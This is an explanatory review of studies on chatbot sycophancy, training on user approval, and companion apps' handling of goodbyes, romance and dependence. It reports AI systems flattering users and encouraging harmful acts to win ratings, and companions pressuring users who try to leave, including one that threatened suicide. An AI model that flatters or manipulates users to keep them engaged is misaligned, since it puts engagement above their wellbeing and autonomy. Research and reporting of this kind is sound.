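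The study's main limit is that its users were language models following instructions. Testing the idea on real people would have meant having a chatbot encourage them to drink or steal. Because the researchers decided what gameable users would reward, the experiment shows the effect of training on such feedback but not how many people would give it. They acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic, because users who took the harmful step had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. The models were small, and most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges because training on longer ones was unstable.

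### What real users approve of

Meta has tested a milder form of this training on the public. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart, or "Love", reactions that people leave on about one in a thousand of Meta AI's messages. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would earn a heart and added it to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, much as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o.

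Han and colleagues then compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million user messages. The version that gave hearts a light weight received 9.7% more hearts than the version that ignored them, and the version that gave them a heavier weight received 28% more. Both scored worse on the company's own measures of helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further with the heavier weight. Safety fell partly because users seldom put a heart on a refusal, so the reward model gave lower scores to some correct refusals. They judged the lighter weight a reasonable balance.

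When the training was pushed too far, chatbots also kept signing off with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation. Chai's labels counted the last replies before a user left as failures, so training on them would have discouraged the same goodbye. A model can therefore learn opposite habits from two signals that both seem to measure how much people like it. Meta's test confirms that training on real approval changes a chatbot's behavior and makes it somewhat less safe, but a fall in an average score doesn't show whether most of the harm fell on a few vulnerable users.

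The experiment by Williams and colleagues also depends on some people rewarding replies that are bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such people among users of Anthropic's Claude. They used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations for ones that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. In one recurring pattern, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and seemed to send them unchanged. Severe risk of false beliefs, the most common kind of severe case, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

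In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. This is some evidence that gameable users exist outside simulations, but it doesn't show how many there are. The researchers measured the potential for harm more often than harm itself, and the few people who press a rating button may differ from everyone else. Some users may also want to be told what to do. Replacing users' ratings with a more careful judge may not solve the problem, since a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored riskier replies higher.

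Competition for an audience can have similar effects outside private conversations. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write social media posts that simulated audiences would like. Engagement rose by 7.5%, while disinformation rose by 188.6% and the promotion of harmful behavior by 16.3%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

### How agreement affects the person who receives it

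*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiments on people, which concern quarrels. The study first found that 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, on average. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of them. The tests date from March to August 2025, according to a preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), and covered models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, so they don't describe the models of late 2026.

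In three experiments with 2,405 Americans, the researchers then compared sycophantic replies with critical ones. In two, participants imagined being in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined disputes, where participants rated themselves 62% and 43% more in the right and were 28% and 21% less willing to repair the relationship. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not weaken its influence.

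Participants in the live chat also trusted the flattering chatbot more, rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Training on user approval would reward that flattery, although participants only said they would return, which is weaker evidence than if they had done so.

The size of these effects should be interpreted with some caution because the researchers compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version. They instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's behavior as unreasonable and unjustified, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves or putting them off the chatbot.

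Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. People who discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic chatbot reported more emotional support than those who used the neutral one, but no more useful information. In a three-week trial, the sycophantic group also ended up slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others.

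In another of their experiments, 500 people tried three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose one to continue with. 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mainly because they found it easy to talk to and felt understood. Choosing it doesn't make someone gameable in the harmful sense, since a sympathetic listener is fine for most everyday problems. But nearly half chose another, so a company that gave everyone the most popular style would flatter many people who don't want it. A chatbot that adapted to each person's ratings would satisfy more people, while flattering only those who rate flattery highly.

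### Other causes of sycophancy

A model can become sycophantic even if nobody trains it for engagement. After pretraining, developers usually tune a model on example requests with suitable replies, then on judgments of which of two replies is better. Many researchers have blamed this last stage for sycophancy, on the theory that judges prefer replies that agree with them.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a slight preference of this kind can grow. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their idealized account, the probability of a reply y after training is

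P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × e^(β × r(y))

where r(y) is the reward for the reply and β measures how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose that every reply agreeing with a user's false claim earns g more reward than every reply correcting it. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βg). A model that agreed with the claim 20% of the time would do so about 40% of the time if βg were 1, and 65% of the time if βg were 2. If corrections earned more, the same pressure would reduce agreement. A model that never agreed with the claim in the first place would have nothing to amplify.

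The amplification does not depend on who supplied the judgments, so even judgments from paid raters with no stake in engagement can cause it. Shapira and colleagues also prove a similar result for best-of-N selection, the method Chai used. Their proposed fix subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic.

The preference for agreement that starts this seems weak and uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one in three public collections of human judgments. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in a collection of paid workers' choices, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on replies, and 1.5 in a third collection, which sampled annotators from five countries. In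 many of these cases, agreement was appropriate because the user was right.

The collections differed more when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships. Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points and the paid workers by 3.4, while the annotators in the third collection slightly favored the less agreeable one. The questions and replies also differed, so the results don't cleanly compare users with paid raters. Still, they suggest that developers can reduce the problem by choosing whom they ask for ratings and how they ask.

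Many developers now have AI models grade replies, and the grading instructions can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with graders told to emphasize values such as supportiveness, empathy or social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with graders told to play those values down. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect, so the result shows that well-meant instructions can cause sycophancy, but not how often they do.

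Much of the sycophancy is present before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. On a test of excessive emotional validation and similar habits, the models scored between 41% and 53% after pretraining and between 75% and 84% after tuning on example replies. Preference training then raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons across three tests, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and learned from ordinary pairs of replies, so the study does not show how repeated training on users' own ratings would have affected them.

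The answer also depends on what counts as sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. When a question came with a wrong suggestion, even models that had only been pretrained shifted toward it, and they shifted more when it came from a professor than from someone described as usually wrong. They presumably learned this from human writing, in which experts are more often right. But when a user merely objected to an answer the model had already given, the pretrained models mostly kept it, while every later version dropped correct answers more often than the pretrained model it came from.

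That second result seems to conflict with one by Yang and colleagues, whose pretrained models gave up correct answers more often than the tuned ones, but the tests were different. Yang and colleagues followed a simple objection with appeals to authority, arguments and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues gave the model no reason to change its answer. Pretrained models may give in to apparent evidence, and later training may make them more likely to give in when a user is simply displeased.

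Sycophancy has many sources, so a chatbot that flatters people was not necessarily trained for engagement. Developers are still responsible for the examples and graders they choose, and a company has less reason to correct a flattering model that brings people back.

Sycophancy can also increase after training has ended. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, without any retraining on the user's approval.

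## How companion apps respond when users try to leave

A user who says goodbye has told the chatbot that they want to leave, while a company that earns more from longer conversations would rather they stayed. It can be harder to tell whether a flattering reply serves the user or the company, because the user may want flattery. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion products respond when users say goodbye.

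The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to software by searching three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "ttyl". People said goodbye in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness app, and in about 12% of conversations from an earlier experiment in which people talked to a GPT-4 companion every day for a week. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and the rate passed 50% in some of the longest. Most people close the app without saying goodbye, but people who have talked for a long time often say it before they leave, which gives the app a chance to respond.

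### The audit of six apps

The researchers then tested Flourish and five more commercial apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI and Chai. GPT-4o played the user and made small talk for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a prewritten goodbye and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times per app, each time with a new account or conversation. The user's side of all 1,200 conversations was therefore simulated, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells". Using a model as the user made the apps easier to compare, but the researchers couldn't see how an app would reply to someone who had confided in it for months.

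Two of the authors sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressing the user to answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | An offer to show a selfie taken that day | 16% |
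| Claiming that the user may not leave | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on with the conversation | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. The most common tactic is also the mildest, and a friend might say the same thing at the end of an evening. Telling users they aren't allowed to leave is harder to excuse, and about 50 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish did so.

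The rate of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Press reports often give an overall figure of 43%, as Tangermann does in *Dark Pattern Trap*. That figure comes from the paper's abstract, but the paper's results section gives 37.4%, as does Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). The counts for each app add up to 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000, which supports the lower figure. Including Flourish would lower the rate to 31%. The researchers don't explain the 43%, which may be left over from an earlier draft.

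Flourish gave no manipulative replies. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time. Its result shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. The business model may not explain the difference, because Flourish also has a different purpose from the other apps and presumably gives its chatbot different instructions.

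Chai's result is more surprising, since it had the lowest rate of the five despite its earlier work on selecting replies that kept people talking. The company may have changed its system since 2023, and the auditors tested Chai through a programming interface, which may not behave exactly like the app. A friendly question about tomorrow's plans could also prolong a conversation without counting as manipulation. Still, the ranking is some evidence that the apps with the most manipulative goodbyes are not necessarily the ones that trained hardest on conversation length.

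### How people reacted

De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether the tactics work, with 3,458 American adults in total (the abstract gives 3,300). In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then had to send a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the audit. The experiment omitted the remaining tactic, ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then end the chat or continue for up to ten more minutes. In the last experiment, 1,137 other people read a single exchange from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

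| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intent to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving hurts the chatbot | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| User may not leave | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Something the user will miss | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

The widely quoted claim that manipulation increases engagement up to 14 times is based on message counts. People sent an average of 3.60 messages after the most effective reply, in which Jessie asked to say "one more thing", compared with 0.23 after a neutral farewell. The ratio is so large because hardly anyone answers a plain goodbye. The tactic added about three messages and 80 seconds on average.

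In the second experiment, 1,160 people chatted for 5 or 15 minutes and then received either the "one more thing" reply or a neutral farewell. Those who received the "one more thing" reply were much more curious about what the chatbot would say next (about 68 out of 100, compared with 51), but both groups expected to enjoy continuing about equally, so enjoyment does not explain the extra time. The reply worked as well after 5 minutes as after 15.

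In the first experiment, anger also helped explain why people sent more messages after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests short, irritated replies. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued. Participants repeated that they were leaving in about 75% of them and answered politely in 43%. One participant, whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm in the role-play, offered to come back after eight in the evening. A company that measures conversation length would count a second, polite goodbye as more engagement. Michal Luria, who studies manipulative chatbot design at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas (2026) in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* that almost all users realize they are talking to an AI, but that knowing this doesn't change how their brains respond.

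The experiments have two weaknesses. The participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may not have wanted to leave, and none of them had an existing relationship with Jessie. The neutral farewell also gave people nothing to answer, while the other replies contained a question, an accusation or a promise, so part of the effect may come from politeness. A harmless question such as "Will you be up early tomorrow?" might also have kept some people talking, and the experiments don't show how much manipulation adds to that.

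The risk to companies depends on the tactic. Claims that the user may not leave, or that leaving hurts the chatbot, made people much more likely to say that they would quit the app, criticize it to others or think that the company deserved a lawsuit. The "one more thing" reply had no significant effect on any of these, although it gained the most messages. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. That may be overstated, since participants in the last experiment rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. They may have noticed the manipulation without minding enough to leave. Either way, a company worried about losing customers would have reason to drop the first two tactics and keep the "one more thing" reply.

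### Breakups with AI partners

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats in response to prompts about moments such as bedtime conversations. Six of the 16 had their relationship with an assistant product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok.

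The worst case involved a woman who had been in a relationship with a Character.AI character for several months. He insulted her and told her to change out of a dress before a party. When she tried to end the relationship, he wrote that he would kill himself if she left. She knew he wasn't real, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off AI relationships. Another woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt her decision. When she logged in again years later for the study, the companion wrote that it had missed her.

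But Replika had also told this second woman that it might be good for her to go out and talk to people, and that she would always have Replika. This is closer to what a supportive friend might say. The study shows what a companion's resistance to a breakup looks like to someone who is attached to it. It can't show how often companions resist, because it had only 16 participants, some of whom the researchers recruited because they had posted about their relationships online.

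Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships to get them to act in the product's interest instead of their own. They conclude that companies design companions to hold on to users. That conclusion goes beyond their evidence, because chats and interviews show what the companions wrote but not why.

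### People who say they are addicted

Many people struggle to stop using a chatbot even when it doesn't plead with them to stay. For *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched 14 Reddit forums for posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. Three researchers analyzed the 334 relevant entries, all written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025.

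The researchers found three main patterns. In 125 entries, people were absorbed in stories and characters they created with the chatbot, which the researchers call escapist roleplay. In 86, people were attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and in 13 they couldn't stop asking it for information. The remaining entries did not clearly fit any type. The number of people hooked on stories is notable because most research on chatbot addiction concerns companionship. Someone who runs twenty plots at once may have no attachment to any one character, and a ban on guilt-tripping farewells would do little for them.

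The researchers trace all three patterns to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with very little effort. This explanation doesn't require manipulation. A novel ends and a friend gets tired of a topic, but a chatbot will continue any story in whatever direction the user likes.

Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described the chatbot dominating the person's thoughts, 32% described conflict with work or other parts of life, and 23% described failed attempts to cut back. One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app. These failed attempts fit the definition of compulsive use much better than the extra 80 seconds in the experiments do. But the researchers searched for words such as "addiction", so the percentages describe people who already believed they had a problem, and nobody diagnosed them.

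Different strategies also seemed to help people with different patterns of use. People hooked on roleplay described hobbies or other outlets, such as writing or gaming, as helpful in 18 of the 19 entries about them. Spending more time with other people helped in all four entries from people attached to a companion, but in none of the three from people hooked on roleplay. People described simply trying to quit as helpful in 13 entries and unhelpful in 15. These numbers are too small to guide treatment, but they suggest that people miss different things when they stop.

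### Features that remove stopping points

The likely cause of a feature that makes stopping harder varies from feature to feature. The company may have designed it, or the model may have learned it in training on ratings or usage, or copied it from human writing in its training data, including fiction about jealous lovers. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists commercial incentives, training objectives and training data as separate possible causes of harmful behavior, and presents them as hypotheses for others to test.

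Companion apps are always available because software doesn't need sleep, but companies choose whether to add stopping points, and most companions have none. Knox and colleagues describe a Replika user who had begun to worry about what would happen to the companion if the user could no longer talk to it. They contrast this with the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet from the 1990s. Some Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and moved away, which gave the child a happy ending. A company could write a similar ending for a companion, though many users would object.

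**Memory** is also a design decision, because engineers have to build a system that stores details and returns them to the model. Users benefit from it, and one of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt truly cared for when her companion mentioned something she had told it long before. But memory also makes leaving harder. Shen and colleagues report that when users try to delete a Character.AI account, a message warns that they will lose "the love that we shared" and the memories they have together. This is the clearest evidence of design in any of these studies, because the message is built into the app rather than generated by a chatbot playing a character.

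**Notifications** require software that determines when to contact someone, so the company must have designed that part, though the model may still write the messages. When one participant in the breakup study visited her boyfriend in another city, her Character.AI companion sent her notifications asking why she was with someone else. Character.AI presumably didn't plan that message, but it did build the system that let the character contact her during the visit.

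In one case of **paid intimacy**, a woman who used an app called BIMOBIMO said that her AI boyfriend would block her during arguments until she won him back. The arguments quickly used up her free messages, and she then had to pay for more. The company set the message limit, but the model might have learned to quarrel from romance stories. If quarrels became more common as users approached the limit, that would be strong evidence that the company had planned them or had trained the model to increase sales.

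Companies also sell realism. *Cruel Companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) lists human-like avatars and customizable personalities among the common features of companion apps. One man in the breakup study wanted to leave an app called Kindroid, but its characters' moving faces drew him back. He also thought the $40 he paid was worth it because he felt his companion understood what it was like to be autistic. Even if the app does help him, he may still be unable to leave when he wants to.

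**Escalating closeness** is the hardest to explain. A woman who used Claude and Gemini said her relationship became romantic after the chatbot finished an essay by thanking its "human partner". A man using ChatGPT set up a scene in which he and his companion slept in separate rooms, but the companion climbed into his bed. Companies probably didn't instruct these assistants to seduce users, since they don't sell them as romantic partners. The models may have followed the users' lead, continued the scene as a romance novel would, or learned from ratings that people like affection.

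An older case makes copying from human writing more plausible. In 2023, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that he wasn't happily married and was really in love with the chatbot. Microsoft had built Bing to help people search the web and had no obvious reason to want it to act jealous. Human writing contains many such declarations, and the model may have produced one because the conversation had started to resemble a love story.

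### Evidence that could separate the causes

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether manipulative farewells come from companies' instructions, from training or from neither. Characters written by users can't be the whole explanation, because Replika supplies its own companion and 31% of its farewells were manipulative. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, though, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and some characters are possessive because users wrote them that way. Character.AI has one called "possessive boyfriend". A user also wrote the character who threatened suicide, basing it on a book character the woman didn't know.

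An investigator with access to a company's systems could learn much more by sending the same thousand goodbyes to several versions of its chatbot. Suppose the finished product gives manipulative replies to 30% of them. If the rate falls to 5% when the investigator removes the company's written instructions, those instructions are the main cause. If the rate stays at 30%, but is only 5% in a copy saved before the model was trained on ratings or usage, that training is responsible. If a model that has only been pretrained gives such replies whenever it plays a jealous character, but almost never when it plays a calm one, it is probably copying jealous characters in stories.

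The causes can also combine. A model might copy a clingy goodbye from fiction, and a company might then release that version because it did well in an A/B test, as the flattering GPT-4o update did. Only the company's test records could show this, particularly if they included evidence that staff had read the farewells before choosing the version.

It would be easier for outsiders to repeat the audit. De Freitas and colleagues had finished theirs by May 2025, so the companies have had plenty of time to read about how their apps respond when users say goodbye. If an app still tells users they may not leave, its maker knows, wherever the model first learned to say it.

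## What weeks of use do to users

The farewell experiments measured a few extra messages in one sitting, but people may talk to the same chatbot for months. Over that time, they may enjoy it less but feel more drawn to it.

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience, or getting pleasure from it, from wanting it, or feeling a pull to seek it out or continue. The two usually rise and fall together, so a person who tires of a hobby does less of it. But a gambler who once loved roulette may now feel mostly dread as the wheel spins and still open the betting site every night. Wanting that persists after liking fades is a warning sign of dependence.

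However, a gap doesn't prove that use is compulsive. Couples stay together after the early excitement fades, often because trust and understanding have grown.

### A month with warm and cold chatbots

Kirk and colleagues designed their four-week trial to look for such a gap. They took Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model and trained a steering vector v, a list of numbers that shifts the model toward relationship-seeking replies. At one layer of the network, they replaced the model's internal state a with

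a + λv

where λ sets the dose. They used five doses, from −1 (formal and relationship-avoiding) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (the most relationship-seeking). Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can undo those by asking the chatbot to act more like a friend or a tool. When the researchers simulated such requests, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered models barely moved.

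The researchers asked each of the 2,028 British adults in the trial to talk to one version of the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK politics, and gave half a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. A comparison group of 1,506 people had a single session and, about a month later, answered follow-up questions. Nearly 90% of each group finished.

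The table compares the warm versions (λ above zero) with the cold ones (λ below zero). Differences are in points on a 0–100 scale unless marked otherwise.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was, whole month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
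| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 standard deviations (not significant) |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

"Engaging" here refers to a rating on a scale from boring to engaging, not to time spent or return visits, which the researchers largely fixed by paying people to talk on a schedule. The warm models' advantage shrank because their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session while the cold models' ratings rose by 0.19. Over the 19 sessions after the first, the warm models lost about 3 points and the cold ones gained nearly 4. People tired slightly of the warm chatbots, but more than half of the change came from people getting used to the cold ones.

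Signs of wanting rose instead. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations, which the researchers call separation distress, rose by about 2 points a week across all versions and slightly faster for the warm ones. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the warm models. This pattern looks less like a maturing friendship, in which understanding should grow as the novelty wears off. However, most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may partly reflect the end of the study rather than a steadily growing need.

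The researchers also sorted participants by whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen. Both rose for 45% of people and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less. With warm models, about one extra person in every 23 showed this last pattern. Among people who also discussed personal matters, it was one extra person in every 11. Small changes in the ratings were enough to put someone in this group, so the 23% are not all dependent on the chatbot.

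Users' ratings of how engaging the chatbot was, their attachment to it and their interest in future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth of about λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as λ = 0.28. A company that kept adjusting its chatbot's warmth to make it more engaging might therefore stop well short of the warmest setting, but near the one that produced the most attachment. If it relied on ratings from first conversations, it would overestimate how much people would like that setting a month later.

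The model also became more sycophantic as it became warmer, with its score on sycophancy tests rising from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range than in the trial. Some of the effects on attachment may therefore come from the model agreeing with users rather than from its friendliness.

Several expected effects did not appear. Memory had no measurable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their health. People clearly noticed the memory, though, and it made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend. At the end of the study, 44% of people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, but the rate did not differ significantly between warm and cold versions on average. The rate was highest for moderately warm versions, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Of those, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for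 the other versions. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session. That comparison is weaker evidence than the comparisons between versions, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long and single-session studies.

The lack of any health benefit is one of the clearest results. Warm models slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect faded over the weeks. The margins of error rule out all but very small differences in emotional or social health between warm and cold versions. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. But they did no worse than people who had only one session, so the personal conversations may have taken up time without helping, rather than doing direct harm.

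### Why heavy use and poor outcomes go together

Kirk and colleagues set how often people talked to the chatbot, but a study by OpenAI and MIT's Media Lab gave participants more freedom to choose how much they used ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that 981 of the 2,539 people who joined completed the study.

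On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. Because the study had no group that went without a chatbot, the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, caused these changes. Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialized less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use than those who used it less, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores.

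Nobody assigned participants to use the chatbot heavily, so this result doesn't establish that heavy use harms people, although it is often taken as evidence of that. Suppose someone's partner leaves in the second week. They may feel lonelier, see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT for half an hour each night, even if the chatbot has no effect on their loneliness. Adjusting for how lonely they were on the first day doesn't solve this, because the breakup came later. The same correlation would also appear if the chatbot made people lonelier, or if loneliness and use increased each other. In their joint summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, OpenAI and MIT Media Lab describe the links with extended use as correlations that are "not causal".

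Heavy users were heavy only compared with other participants. People used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most people reported almost none.

The features that the researchers assigned had mixed effects. For the same amount of use, people in both voice groups ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though these advantages faded with longer daily use. People used the engaging voice the longest, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, but it did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice. This counts against the view that whatever increases engagement harms users. But the voices changed how long people talked, so comparing people with equal use is not the same as comparing the groups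 as the researchers assigned them.

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT use. They ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to detect emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection, and received 4,076 survey replies. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never showed a given cue. In the top tenth, the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people in more than half of conversations. A company that looked only at averages could easily miss these people, just as it could miss the 2% of users who were gameable in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

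The trial gives firmer evidence about whether talking to a chatbot changes whom people want to confide in. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*, reanalyzed the 981 participants' answers. Over the month, the share who would choose AI to talk about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (participants could choose both). Interest in AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among those assigned personal topics and 9.5 among those who chose their own, but fell slightly among those assigned non-personal topics. Because the researchers assigned topics at random, the content of the conversations probably caused the difference.

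A change in preference isn't necessarily harmful. In two further experiments with 944 people, Shi and colleagues had participants describe an emotional experience to either an AI or a stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70% of those who talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who talked to a stranger. People also found AI more supportive than they had expected, so some may simply have learned that it was useful to them. The concern is that they might then turn to friends less often, which the researchers did not measure.

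### Evidence that companions help

Companion products can relieve loneliness, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) measured how lonely people felt before and after talking to a companion. Talking to the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another experiment, the companion kept reducing loneliness over a week. The best explanation for the effect was that people felt heard. Participants also underestimated beforehand how much the companion would help.

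A stranger is an easy comparison to match, however, and a week is too short to show whether someone's social life has changed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, describes a study in which texting an AI every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned fellow participant. The human partners may have had an advantage, because they had met the participants briefly in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

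*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a longer trial of Flourish, the wellness app that gave no manipulative farewells in the audit of companion apps. The trial followed students at several institutions for six weeks. Those who received the app felt more positive emotion than the comparison group by the fourth week, and the difference was larger by the sixth (0.33 standard deviations, usually considered small to moderate). They used it on about 3.5 days a week, although the study required only two. This is good evidence that repeated conversations with a chatbot can help people, but Flourish is designed to improve well-being, so the result may not apply to apps that sell romance or open-ended roleplay.

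Some people also describe benefits that an average could hide. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports that young adults in relationships with AI companions used them for support between therapy sessions. One woman said her companion made her feel "much more emotionally stable" and helped her keep taking her medication. Liu and colleagues surveyed regular companion users and identified seven types of user. Some had gained social confidence, while others seemed at risk of further isolation. These accounts don't show how users would have fared without the chatbot, but they are a reason not to assume that everyone who relies on one is worse off.

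### Two weeks without AI and a year with companions

Researchers can get around the problem with heavy use by taking the chatbot away from people chosen at random. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the most common assistants.

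Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the other group, by about 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among those who replied. Their mood and general well-being did not improve significantly. The result is surprising because few of them used ChatGPT for company. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3% of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some of those who stopped asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead. An assistant product may therefore reduce contact with people just by answering questions that would have started a conversation.

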